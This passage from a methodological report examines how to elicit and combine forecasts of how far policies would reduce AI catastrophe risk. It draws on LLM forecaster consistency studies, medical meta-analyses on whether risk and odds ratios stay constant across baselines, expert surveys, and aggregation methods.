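Researchers can test consistency without waiting to see whether the forecast events happen. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models about logically related events and checked whether the answers obeyed ten rules of probability. Three of the rules, including the previous section's weighted-average rule for overall forecasts, involve conditional probabilities.

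Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. They counted answers as inconsistent if the violation was at least as large as giving one party a 50% chance of winning an election and the only other party 60%. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the three conditional checks and a simple rewording test.

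| Rule | Failures on prediction-market questions | Failures on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 30% | 54% |
| P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |
| Two wordings of the same question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |

Many of these violations were large. The average violation of the weighted-average rule was four to five times the threshold, about as bad as giving the two parties 50% and 70%.

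All the models in the study date from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so these rates are a poor guide to those of current models. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%". This is an impression rather than a measured failure rate, and it concerns a much simpler rule than those for conditional probabilities.

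The threshold is too lenient for AI catastrophes. A model that gave a probability of 0.1% for one wording of a question and 1% for another would pass the trading measure, because a trader could guarantee only a small profit from the difference. But the same relative reduction would produce an absolute reduction ten times as large from 1% as from 0.1%. A test for catastrophe forecasts should measure the ratio between the answers as well as the possible profit.

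#### Why consistency is not accuracy

Paleka and colleagues found that models with fewer violations tended to forecast better, but the strength of the link depended on the rule. For the first rule in the table, the correlation between violations and forecasting error was between 0.69 and 0.92, depending on the questions and the measure. For the weighted-average rule, the most relevant to policy, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers for consistency. It did better on the rules it was adjusted for, but its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the weighted-average rule.

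A model could pass every consistency test on policy effects by using the same ratio each time. Suppose it always answers that a policy removes 30% of the risk, and calculates the residual risk and the absolute reduction from that. Its answers will agree however a researcher words the question. But if three policies actually remove 0%, 10% and 60% of the risk, the model is wrong about all three and doesn't help anyone choose between them.

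The studies by Lee, Li and Paleka and their respective colleagues don't directly show whether models are consistent between percentages and percentage points, because none of them had a model state the same policy's effect in both forms. Researchers could test this by asking a model for the baseline risk, the residual risk and each kind of reduction in separate sessions, with many repetitions. They should also include placebo policies, such as a law that only renames a regulator, because a model could consistently predict the same 30% reduction from the renaming as from mandatory safety testing without forecasting the effect of either law.

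## Is a policy's proportional effect the same at high and low baselines?

Suppose optimistic forecasters estimate that a licensing law would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.6%, and a minister whose own baseline is 50% wants to use their estimate. Applying the relative reduction of 40% gives a cut of 20 percentage points, applying the odds ratio gives about 13 points, and applying the absolute reduction gives 0.4 points. Each calculation holds a different measure constant across baselines, so at most one of them can be right.

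All three may be wrong, depending on why the forecasters are optimistic. If they think AI is easy to make safe, they may expect the law to work well for the same reason, and a minister who thinks the problem is hard shouldn't accept their 40%.

### Evidence from medical trials

Doctors face the same problem as the minister when they apply a trial's result to patients who are healthier or sicker than the participants. Medical researchers call a measure of effect "portable" if it doesn't change with the baseline risk, and they can look for such measures in many thousands of trials.

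On average, both ratios vary less from trial to trial than the absolute reduction does. *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) found this in a sample of 551 systematic reviews, each of which collects the trials on one medical question. Neither ratio was more consistent than the other. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) compared the measures in 64,929 meta-analyses, which pool the results of such trials. It used I², an estimate of how much of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance. I² was more than one percentage point higher for the absolute reduction than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and more than one point lower in only 10% to 15%. Zhao and colleagues offer this as supporting evidence rather than proof, because I² is very uncertain.

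Treatment for high blood pressure had the same risk ratio at a low and a high baseline in one example. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses published figures for two groups of patients, whose risks of a stroke within five years were 1.5% and 20% without treatment. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so it removed 0.6 percentage points from the lower risk and 8 from the higher one. The odds ratio was almost constant too, at 0.60 and 0.55. For the high-risk group, the low-risk group's risk ratio predicts a treated risk of 12%, which is correct, and its odds ratio predicts 13%.

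For patients with a 90% risk, the same two ratios would give risks of 54% and 84%. So the choice between them matters mainly to people who think a catastrophe is likely.

In a second sample, of 114 meta-analyses, Deeks found that when a treatment aimed to prevent something bad, the largest absolute benefits came in the trials with the highest baseline risks. A constant risk ratio predicts this pattern. If treatments instead multiplied the chance of escaping the bad outcome by a fixed factor, the largest absolute benefits would come at the lowest baseline risks. AI safety policies also aim to prevent something bad, so this mildly supports applying the same relative reduction at different baselines, at least within the range of risks that trials usually cover.

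### The dispute over odds ratios

In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research* (2020), Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues called on medical researchers to replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. They showed mathematically that the risk ratio moves towards 1 as an outcome becomes more common, even if the treatment is just as strong. They also found no relationship between the odds ratio and the baseline in 140,620 trials. To predict a patient's risk, they would apply the odds ratio to that patient's baseline and convert the result into a probability.

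The mathematical argument by Doi and colleagues depends on what "just as strong" means. They held the odds ratio fixed while they varied the baseline, so the risk ratio had to change. If they had held the risk ratio fixed, the odds ratio would have changed instead. Xiao, Chu and colleagues call the argument circular for this reason in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), and they seem to be right.

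The analysis of trials by Doi and colleagues is also open to objection, because it pooled trials from 14,960 meta-analyses of unrelated treatments, which can hide a pattern that exists within each one. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, examined 40,243 meta-analyses one at a time. In most of them, the odds ratio tended to be higher in trials with lower baselines. In nearly half of the meta-analyses, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline was above 0.5 or below -0.5.

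That result probably overstates the problem. Some of these meta-analyses contained only three trials, and three trials will show a perfect rank correlation by chance a third of the time. Chance also tends to make the correlation negative, because each trial's untreated group supplies both the baseline and the denominator of the odds ratio. If that group happens to have few events, the baseline looks low and the odds ratio looks high.

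Doi and colleagues defended their view in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022). They accept that people may misread an odds ratio as a risk ratio, but consider this trivial compared with the risk ratio's dependence on the baseline. Xiao and colleagues compared both ratios in 20,198 meta-analyses and found that the portability of each varied by setting. In some, the risk ratio was portable and the odds ratio was not. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting how a treatment's effect changes with the baseline, whichever measure researchers choose.

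The disagreement continues. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cites Doi and colleagues for the argument that one risk ratio can't hold across widely varying baselines because probabilities can't exceed 100%. For example, a drug that doubles a 30% risk of a side effect can't double a 60% risk. This limit only constrains ratios above 1. A policy that halves a risk can halve it at any baseline, so the argument doesn't apply to relative reductions in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

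Another property of odds ratios, non-collapsibility, causes more trouble for forecasters. The odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio in its subgroups, even when every subgroup has the same one. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which it is 2.67 in each half of a population but 2.25 overall. The same thing can happen to one forecaster who is unsure how dangerous AI is. Suppose they think the risk is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, and that a policy would halve the odds in both cases. The risk would fall to 5.3% or 81.8%, so their overall probability would fall from 50% to 43.5%, an odds ratio of 0.77. A second forecaster who also thinks the policy would halve the odds, but is sure the risk is 50%, would expect the risk to fall to 33%.

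Doi and colleagues reply that non-collapsibility is an expected property, not a bias. They are right, but non-collapsibility still means that two people who have the same baseline and agree about the policy's effect on the odds at every level of danger can give different odds ratios.

### Blocking a share of the routes

Patients in trials differ in their actual risk, whereas forecasters who disagree about AI are considering the same world, so their baselines differ only because their beliefs do. Whether one forecaster's relative reduction also applies to another's baseline depends on what else they disagree about.

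Colnet and colleagues prove that if a treatment never causes the outcome it is meant to prevent, the relative reduction equals the share of people who would have had that outcome without the treatment but avoid it with the treatment. For an AI policy, this is the share of otherwise catastrophic futures in which the policy would prevent the catastrophe. Two people with different baselines therefore agree on the relative reduction if and only if they agree on that share.

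Two people with different baselines might agree on a policy's relative effect because they have the same view of how catastrophes start. Suppose both think that 30% of AI catastrophes would begin with the theft of a powerful model, that a security law would prevent every such theft, and that no other catastrophe would happen in those futures. Both then expect the law to reduce the risk by 30%, which is 6 percentage points for the person with a baseline of 20% and 0.6 points for the person with a baseline of 2%.

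The ratio stops being constant if several routes can lead to catastrophe in the same future. Suppose there are many independent routes and a policy blocks half of them, so that the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to its square root. A baseline of 2% then falls to 1%, a relative reduction of 50%, and a baseline of 20% falls to 10.6%, a reduction of 47%. But a baseline of 95% falls only to 77.6%, a reduction of 18%, because most of the futures that end in catastrophe at that baseline have more than one route leading there, and blocking one often isn't enough to prevent it.

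A policy that can itself cause a catastrophe may change the probability of survival by the same proportion at every baseline. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived. It adds 16.7 percentage points to a zero risk of death but only 6.7 points to a risk of 60%, and it multiplies the probability of survival by 5/6 in both cases. A slowdown that provoked a war might work this way. If a policy prevents some catastrophes and causes others, there is no general reason to expect either the risk ratio or the survival ratio to be constant.

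### Easy, intermediate and hopeless worlds

People who disagree about the risk from AI often disagree about how hard the problem is, and this can break the link between a policy's relative effects at different baselines. In the simplest model, the world is one of three kinds. In an easy world, no catastrophe happens whatever governments do. In a hopeless world, a catastrophe happens regardless. In an intermediate world, a catastrophe happens unless governments adopt the policy. If a person gives these worlds probabilities E, I and H, then

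baseline risk = I + H

risk with the policy = H

relative reduction = I/(I + H)

and the absolute reduction is simply I. The table works this out for three imaginary people who all give the intermediate world a probability of 15%.

| | Easy / intermediate / hopeless | Baseline | With the policy | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80 / 15 / 5 | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 75% | 0.21 |
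| Moderate | 50 / 15 / 35 | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 30% | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 5 / 15 / 80 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 16% | 0.21 |

The optimist and the pessimist agree that the policy removes 15 percentage points, but their relative reductions differ almost fivefold. Applying the optimist's 75% reduction to the pessimist's baseline would give an expected cut of 71 points instead of 15, while applying the pessimist's 16% to the optimist's baseline would give about 3.

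These two people also agree on the odds ratio, but only because the probabilities one gives to easy and hopeless worlds are the other's swapped. The moderate's odds ratio is different, so the odds ratio isn't the same at every baseline. A researcher who surveyed only the first two might conclude that it is.

The absolute reductions are equal in this example only because all three people give the intermediate world the same probability, which someone with a baseline of 0.12% could not do. If people agreed that intermediate worlds were three times as likely as hopeless ones, they would all give a relative reduction of 75%, whatever their baselines. The reductions in the three-world model would then match those from the policy that blocks a fixed share of the routes.

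A continuous scale of difficulty gives a third pattern. Suppose a catastrophe happens when the difficulty of making AI safe exceeds the effort put into it, and a policy adds a fixed amount of effort. The policy changes the outcome only if the difficulty lies between the old level of effort and the new one. If each person's uncertainty about the difficulty follows a logistic distribution (which looks much like a bell curve), and people disagree only about its centre, everyone gives the same odds ratio. People with middling baselines expect the largest absolute reduction, because they think the difficulty is probably close to the current level of effort.

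In *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) propose a similar relationship for medicine, in which patients at moderate risk gain most from a treatment. They note that researchers had assumed constant risk ratios or odds ratios on empirical grounds, without a supporting theory.

### Experts and superforecasters compared

The nuclear study is the best available test because experts and superforecasters judged the same policies from different median baselines (5% and 1%, respectively). The table shows each group's median relative reduction, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

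| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 25% (10–51%) | 15% (5–29%) |
| Reviews of accident risks | 20% (6–39%) | 10% (2–25%) |
| AI risk assessment | 20% (4–40%) | 7% (2–17%) |
| Nuclear test ban | 10% (0–33%) | 5% (0–20%) |
| End of the US president's sole launch authority | 10% (0–25%) | 3% (0–17%) |
| Treaty on weapons material | 9% (0–22%) | 3% (0–11%) |
| All six together | 50% (31–80%) | 42% (24–75%) |

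The six policies together cannot lower the probability of catastrophe by the same number of percentage points at high and low baselines. The median expert expected them to remove 2 percentage points, which is twice the median superforecaster's baseline.

A constant relative reduction fits better, but still not well. The experts' median is 1.2 to 3.3 times the superforecasters' in every row. The gap is smallest for the full package, where the middle halves of the two groups largely overlap. Williams and colleagues also averaged each participant's relative reductions for five of the policies, leaving out launch authority because many people thought it would increase the risk. The median of these averages was 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

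The seven rows are much weaker evidence than seven separate studies, because the same people answered every question. Only 37 superforecasters contributed to these figures, so a few who were sceptical of policy in general could have lowered the whole column. Williams and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to tell whether some of the patterns, especially in the questions about policies, were due to chance.

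If the three-world model held with the same intermediate probability for everyone, the group with the lower baseline would have given larger relative reductions. The superforecasters had the lower baseline but gave smaller reductions. However, the two groups differ in more than their baselines. Experts may overrate proposals from their own field, or superforecasters may be too reluctant to move away from their first estimate. The groups may also disagree about where the risk comes from. Participants who expected little from the accident reviews argued that accidents contribute little to nuclear risk, which they could believe whether they thought a catastrophe was likely or unlikely overall.

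#### What group medians can hide

A comparison between groups can show the opposite of the pattern among individuals. Suppose three experts have baselines of 1%, 5% and 25%, and expect the hotline to cut the risk by 40%, 25% and 10% respectively. Three superforecasters have baselines of 0.2%, 1% and 5%, and expect cuts of 25%, 15% and 5%. Each group's medians match the real ones for the hotline. The group with the higher median baseline has the larger median cut, but within each group, people with higher baselines expect smaller cuts.

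Williams and colleagues report indirect evidence about individual experts. They ranked the experts by how accurately each had predicted the median expert's forecast of catastrophe. The least accurate third had a median baseline of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the most accurate. The researchers found no significant correlation between an expert's rank and how effective the expert expected the policies to be. If relative reductions fell steeply as baselines rose, the least accurate third should have tended to expect smaller relative reductions.

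This is only weak evidence, because the ranking is a poor proxy for the baseline and a sample of about a hundred experts could easily be too small to detect a moderate correlation. Relative reductions can also vary for reasons unrelated to the baseline. For example, experts with longer careers expected less from the policies, although their forecasts of catastrophe did not differ significantly from those of newer colleagues.

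Someone could check this more directly by reading individual forecasts off the published charts for the hotline and the accident reviews, then comparing each person's relative reduction with their baseline. But this comparison would have the same problem as the medical correlations, because the relative reduction is calculated from the baseline. A participant who carelessly overstated the baseline would seem to expect a larger relative reduction, so noise alone would make relative reductions appear to rise with the baseline.

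#### The same safeguards at two levels of risk

The same comparison between groups isn't possible for the biosecurity survey, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries give no separate superforecaster figures for the safeguards. The institute does report that superforecasters gave results similar to the experts' for the AI capability scenarios.

They do contain a comparison that the nuclear study lacks, because the same experts judged the same safeguards in two scenarios. In one, AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, and in the other, 50%. The institute says that the safeguards brought the risk back close to the original baseline in both.

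The risk without safeguards was probably lower in the 10% scenario than in the 50% scenario, and if so, the safeguards removed a smaller share of it. They act mainly on the danger that AI adds and leave most of the 0.3% that was there before. In the 50% scenario, they removed 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the increase due to AI. If the risk without safeguards in the 10% scenario was 0.7%, removing 89% of the increase would lower it to about 0.34%, a relative reduction of only 51%. The relative effect therefore rises with the baseline, the reverse of the pattern in the table of optimists and pessimists. A percentage might carry over better between baselines if it described the share of the added risk that a policy removes.

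#### Telling the remaining models apart

Neither study can show whether the risk ratio or the odds ratio carries over better from one baseline to another, because the typical baselines are too low. A policy that halves the odds removes 49.7% of a 1% risk and 48.7% of a 5% risk. No survey of this size could detect that difference when the middle half of experts' answers for the full package ranged from 31% to 80%. At a baseline of 95%, however, halving the odds removes less than 5% of the risk. A clear test would therefore require estimates for the same policy from people who think catastrophe is very likely and people who think it is unlikely.

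Such a test would still measure beliefs. If optimists and pessimists all said that a licensing law would remove 40% of the risk, the minister could reasonably apply 40% to a 50% baseline as a summary of what informed people think. But their agreement wouldn't show that the law would work equally well in an easy world and a hard one, since they could all be making the same mistake.

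## How should estimates from people with different baselines be collected and combined?

Suppose three people estimate how far a licensing law would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

| Respondent | Baseline | Risk with the law | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.05 points |
| Eli | 2% | 1.5% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| Farah | 40% | 36% | 10% | 4 points |

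A researcher who averages the relative reductions will report that the law removes 28% of the risk, while one who averages the absolute reductions will report 1.5 percentage points, which is 11% of the average baseline of 14%. Both calculations are correct, but the average baseline can't be used to convert one result into the other. Multiplying it by the average relative reduction gives 4 points, more than two and a half times the average absolute reduction.

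The 11% is also an average of the three relative reductions, weighted by each person's baseline. Farah's baseline makes up 95% of the total, so the result is close to Farah's 10% and Dana has almost no influence. Averaging absolute reductions therefore mostly reflects the view of the most worried person. The simple average of the relative reductions, 28%, ignores baselines, so Dana's answer counts as much as Farah's, although the absolute reduction Dana expects is one-eightieth the size.

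One dissenter can also dominate an average of relative changes, because a policy can't remove more than 100% of a risk but could multiply it many times. If nine people expect a treaty to halve the risk and a tenth expects it to make catastrophe ten times as likely, the average change is an increase of 45%.

Medians avoid that problem but, as in the nuclear study, the medians of different columns can be inconsistent with one another. They are consistent here only because Eli is in the middle of every column. Suppose three other people expect a policy to lower the risk from 2% to 1.8%, from 4% to 1%, and from 10% to 9%. The median baseline is 4% and the median risk with the policy is 1.8%, which suggests a reduction of 55%. But two of the three people expect a reduction of 10%, so the median of the individual reductions is 10%. The 68% reduction given earlier for the biosecurity safeguards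 was calculated from two medians, so the typical expert's own estimate could be well above or below it.

### Means, medians and the geometric mean of odds

A third way to combine probabilities is the geometric mean of the odds. For three people, this means multiplying their odds together, taking the cube root and converting the result back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this is the same as averaging the log-odds. The next table shows how changing one person's baseline affects the results of the three methods.

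| Baselines | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2% and 40% | 14.0% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Dana says 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 14.0% | 2% | 0.24% |
| Farah says 80% instead of 40% | 27.4% | 2% | 4.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer and barely changes if Dana says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds changes a lot, and the median stays the same.

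The choice of average matters much less when nobody gives an extreme answer. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose models put the chance of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 31%.

The case for the mean is strongest when one of several competing models of the world is right and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the conditions under which each method gives the correct probability. One of their examples is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the correct probability is the average, 55%. Similarly, if Dana,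 Eli and Farah are equally likely to have the right model of AI, the baseline is 14% and the law lowers it by 1.5 percentage points. Of the three methods, only the mean guarantees that the reduction in the combined risk equals the average of the individual reductions.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar problem, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you don't know which to trust. The mean probability is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

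Supporters of the geometric mean reply that a very low probability can reflect strong evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* argues that the geometric mean takes experts seriously when they give low probabilities, while the arithmetic mean does not. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* says the geometric mean can be understood as averaging the experts' evidence. If Dana has found a good reason to think catastrophe is nearly impossible, the combined estimate should reflect how good that reason is.

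But Dana may only mean "very unlikely", and the public's answers changed by a factor of hundreds of thousands when the question's format changed. A single answer of exactly zero also makes the geometric mean zero. Two experts in the nuclear study answered zero, so this method would have put the group's estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe at zero.

Tammet and colleagues find that the geometric mean is exactly right only in narrower cases, for example when two sources repeat the same evidence, or when both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Neither case fits Dana and Farah well. Their probabilities differ, which they wouldn't if both had drawn the same conclusions from the same evidence. Halving everyone's log-odds would raise Dana's estimate to about 3%, still far below Farah's.

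If people had independent evidence, no kind of average would be right. Tammet and colleagues give the example of two sources that start from even odds, see separate evidence and each arrive at 80%. Together they justify 94%, because both sets of evidence support the same conclusion. AI forecasters have mostly read the same arguments, so combining their estimates this way would count the same evidence many times.

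A related adjustment, extremising, averages the log-odds and pushes the result further from 50%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which it improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Extremising is risky for rare catastrophes because a modest adjustment has a large effect. Multiplying the average log-odds of Dana, Eli and Farah by 1.5 lowers the combined baseline from 2.3% to 0.37%.

The disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group in 2023 survived eight weeks of shared argument, so it seems to come more from different views of the world than from different evidence. That favours combining their forecasts with a mean. But each group's forecasts should then be weighted by the probability that its view is right, and the number of people recruited to each group is a poor guide to that probability. The mean of all the final forecasts was about 12% with eleven people in each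 group, but would have been about 8% with twice as many skeptics who made similar forecasts.

The median has a worse problem when a sample contains two camps. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 was 2.2%, which is outside both groups' ranges. It depended on only those two people's forecasts, and recruiting a few more people from either group would have moved it into that group's range. A median summarises a single cluster of opinion well, but a sample with two camps needs a separate median for each.

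The method for combining estimates should also preserve agreement about the policy's effect. If everyone thinks a law would remove 30% of the risk, the mean and the median both fall by 30%. The geometric mean of odds falls by almost that much when all the risks are small, but not when some are large. If everyone thinks the law would halve the odds, the geometric mean of odds halves too, while the odds implied by the mean generally fall by less than half. Researchers have to use the same method for the baseline and the risk with the policy, because taking the median of one and the mean of the other would produce a difference unrelated to the law.

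### Scoring answers by the value of information

Researchers can also calculate a score for each respondent, adjust it for that person's baseline, and then average the adjusted scores. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conditional Trees* to find out which future events would be most informative about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned the events the interviewees suggested into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skeptical superforecasters and eleven concerned experts then judged a selection of these questions. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

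The score, which they call the *value of information*, measures how much a person should expect to learn about extinction from finding out whether an event happens. If U is extinction and c is the event, it is

P(c) × D[P(U if c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U if not c), P(U)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

D[q, p] = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

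An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. But someone who is almost sure that extinction won't happen has little left to learn, so this raw score is always low for people with very low baselines. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divided it by the highest score the person could possibly give, which is what they would gain from learning for certain whether extinction happens:

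−P(U) × ln P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × ln[1 − P(U)]

One superforecaster's answers show how this works. This person gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things such as their bank accounts, elections or the internet, and said that this event would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen must then be about 0.05%, because the event accounts for half of the original 0.1%. The first term of the score is 0.005 × 0.367, or 0.00183, and the second is 0.995 × 0.00015, or 0.00015, which gives a total of 0.00198. The highest possible score at a baseline of 0.1% is 0.00791, so learning whether the event happens would resolve 25% of this person's uncertainty.

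The adjustment can reverse a comparison. A concerned expert with a baseline of 20% might give an event a 50% chance, and might raise the estimate to 25% if it happened or lower it to 15% if it didn't. The expert's raw score would be 0.0079, four times the superforecaster's. But the highest possible score at a baseline of 20% is 0.50, so the event would resolve only 1.6% of the expert's uncertainty.

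Adjusting for baselines doesn't stop one person from dominating an average. The superforecasters' mean score for this event was 3.55%, the highest of any event by 2030, but the respondent with the 25% score contributed 3.1 percentage points of that. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because an apparent outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable, but it is also a reason to publish the individual scores. None of the differences between the superforecasters' average scores was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

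The same respondent had an even larger effect on the average relative change. The event multiplied the superforecasters' risk estimates by 13.4 on average, because one person's estimate rose a hundredfold while the other seven averaged no change: (100 + 7) / 8 = 13.4. Averaging the probabilities first gives a much smaller factor. If the other seven had not changed their forecasts at all, the group's mean would have risen from 0.25% to about 1.5%, a factor of six.

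The Forecasting Research Institute warns in its summary of the study that average relative changes can "tell a quite different story" from the scores. Because different experts had answered different questions, the researchers illustrated the experts' views by multiplying the group's average baseline of about 17% by the average relative change for each event. The result may not match any expert's own forecast. For a scenario of high AI investment and weak safety by 2070, the experts' average factor was 4.2, which would raise the group's baseline to 71%. An expert with a baseline above 24% could not have given a factor that high, because the new probability would have exceeded 100%.

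Adjusting before averaging is useful, but the value of information is the wrong score for a policy's effect. It depends on how likely the policy is to pass, so a law that nobody expects to pass would score close to zero even if it would halve the risk. It also doesn't distinguish good news from bad, and McCaslin and colleagues did not limit the link between an event and extinction to causal effects.

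### Splitting disagreement into baseline and effect

When people disagree about a policy's absolute effect, it helps to know whether they disagree about the danger or about the policy. Since the absolute reduction is the baseline times the relative reduction, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(absolute reduction) = log(baseline) + log(relative reduction)

Variance measures how widely values are spread. The variance of the sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. The covariance is positive if people with higher baselines tend to expect larger relative reductions, and negative if they tend to expect smaller ones.

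Dana, Eli and Farah disagree mainly about the danger, and their disagreement about the law partly offsets this in their absolute reductions. The variance of the base-10 logarithms is 1.13 for their baselines and 0.08 for their relative reductions. Adding twice the covariance, which is −0.61, gives 0.60 for the absolute reductions. Farah's baseline is 400 times Dana's, but Farah's relative reduction is a fifth of Dana's, so Farah's absolute reduction is only 80 times as large.

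The covariance belongs to neither part, so a claim that "80% of the disagreement is about the baseline" depends on how the researcher divided the covariance between them. Publishing both parts and the covariance is safer.

The nuclear study gives an example of what a split might look like. The experts' median baseline was five times the superforecasters', while their median relative reduction for all six policies together was only 1.2 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in baselines therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between the groups' absolute reductions. This is a recalculation from group medians, so it does not measure disagreement within each group.

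A larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used a related method. It asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public to forecast outcomes such as economic growth. Respondents gave an overall forecast, a forecast for each of three speeds of AI progress, and the probability they assigned to each speed. Because each person answered all the parts, the researchers could separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what it will do to the economy. Experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects.

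In forecasts of growth in 2050, 26% of the total variance came from experts disagreeing about growth at the same speed of AI progress. Only 0.3% came from differences in the probabilities they gave to each speed, and most of the rest was each expert's own uncertainty. Without separate questions about speed and growth, readers could easily have mistaken the disagreement about growth for one about the pace of AI.

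For policies, the logarithmic split has a serious limitation, which is that zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. At least a quarter of the nuclear experts expected no reduction from the test ban, and some expected other policies to increase the risk. Leaving these people out would hide the most important disagreement of all, about whether a policy works. For any two people, there is an exact split that avoids logarithms:

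difference in absolute reduction = (average relative reduction × difference in baseline) + (average baseline × difference in relative reduction)

Farah's absolute reduction is 3.5 percentage points larger than Eli's. Farah's higher baseline adds 6.65 points to the gap, and Farah's lower estimate of the law's relative reduction subtracts 3.15. The same formula works if one of them thinks the law has no effect or increases the risk.

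### A question design

All of these calculations need both probabilities from the same person, so a survey should ask each respondent for the risk of catastrophe in two worlds that differ only in whether the government adopts the policy. It should also ask how likely adoption is, so that researchers can check the answers against the person's overall forecast. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewers asked how much an event would change the risk but not how likely the event was, and the team later wrote that they should have asked for both. Asking for both risks takes more time, since respondents must give at least two answers per policy instead of one.

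Respondents with low baselines need a scale that lets them enter very small probabilities. An answer box could accept either "0.0004%" or "1 in 250,000" and display the other form beside it, which would at least reveal an error of a few decimal places. But accepting tiny numbers may encourage people to enter them just to mean "very unlikely".

The survey should then show people what their answers imply. If Eli enters 2% and 1.5%, the screen could add that the law lowers the risk by half a percentage point, or by a quarter, and ask whether Eli meant that. McCaslin and colleagues did something similar when they asked superforecasters about sixteen combinations of four events. A spreadsheet showed each person the overall probability of extinction that their sixteen answers implied. People may, however, adjust their answers just to make the summary look more presentable, for example by turning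 a 23% reduction into 25%.

People should be able to revise their answers, because revision can separate mistakes from real disagreement. Researchers should keep both versions. In the main survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the software prompted participants to revise if their answers implied that a single event contributed more risk than their overall estimate, and the researchers followed up on contradictions that remained. This process takes staff time, and a coding error meant that some participants had to review their answers by hand. There is no evidence that the revised forecasts were more accurate, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100.

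Randomising the order of the formats would show whether the first one influences later answers. Half of the respondents could give the two probabilities first and then a percentage reduction, while the other half did the reverse. Nobody would see the implied figures until they had answered in both formats. McCaslin and colleagues randomised the order of their questions, but not of formats. The main drawback is that the study would need a larger sample. If baselines typically vary by a factor of ten either side of the middle, it would need roughly 170 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting that one order doubles the answers. A study with a panel of eight superforecasters could detect only a very large effect.

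Asking about the same policy under slow and rapid AI progress would help show whether its effect depends on the level of danger. Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors did this for the economy, asking how six policies would affect growth and employment both in general and if AI progress was rapid. But asking about two scenarios doubles the number of questions, which is a burden on respondents. McCaslin and colleagues told superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, or more than four hours, and gave the busier experts only three or six questions each. If different people see different policies, each person should still give a baseline and a risk with the policy for every policy they see, so that each reduction can be calculated from that person's own baseline.

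Guesses about experts' views can be badly wrong, even when they come from people who know the experts well. To save experts' time, McCaslin and colleagues had five people who knew the concerned experts well guess their views, and used the guesses to narrow down 75 questions. For events by 2030, the guessed ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own. One question, picked at random from those with poor guessed ratings, ranked second when the experts judged it.

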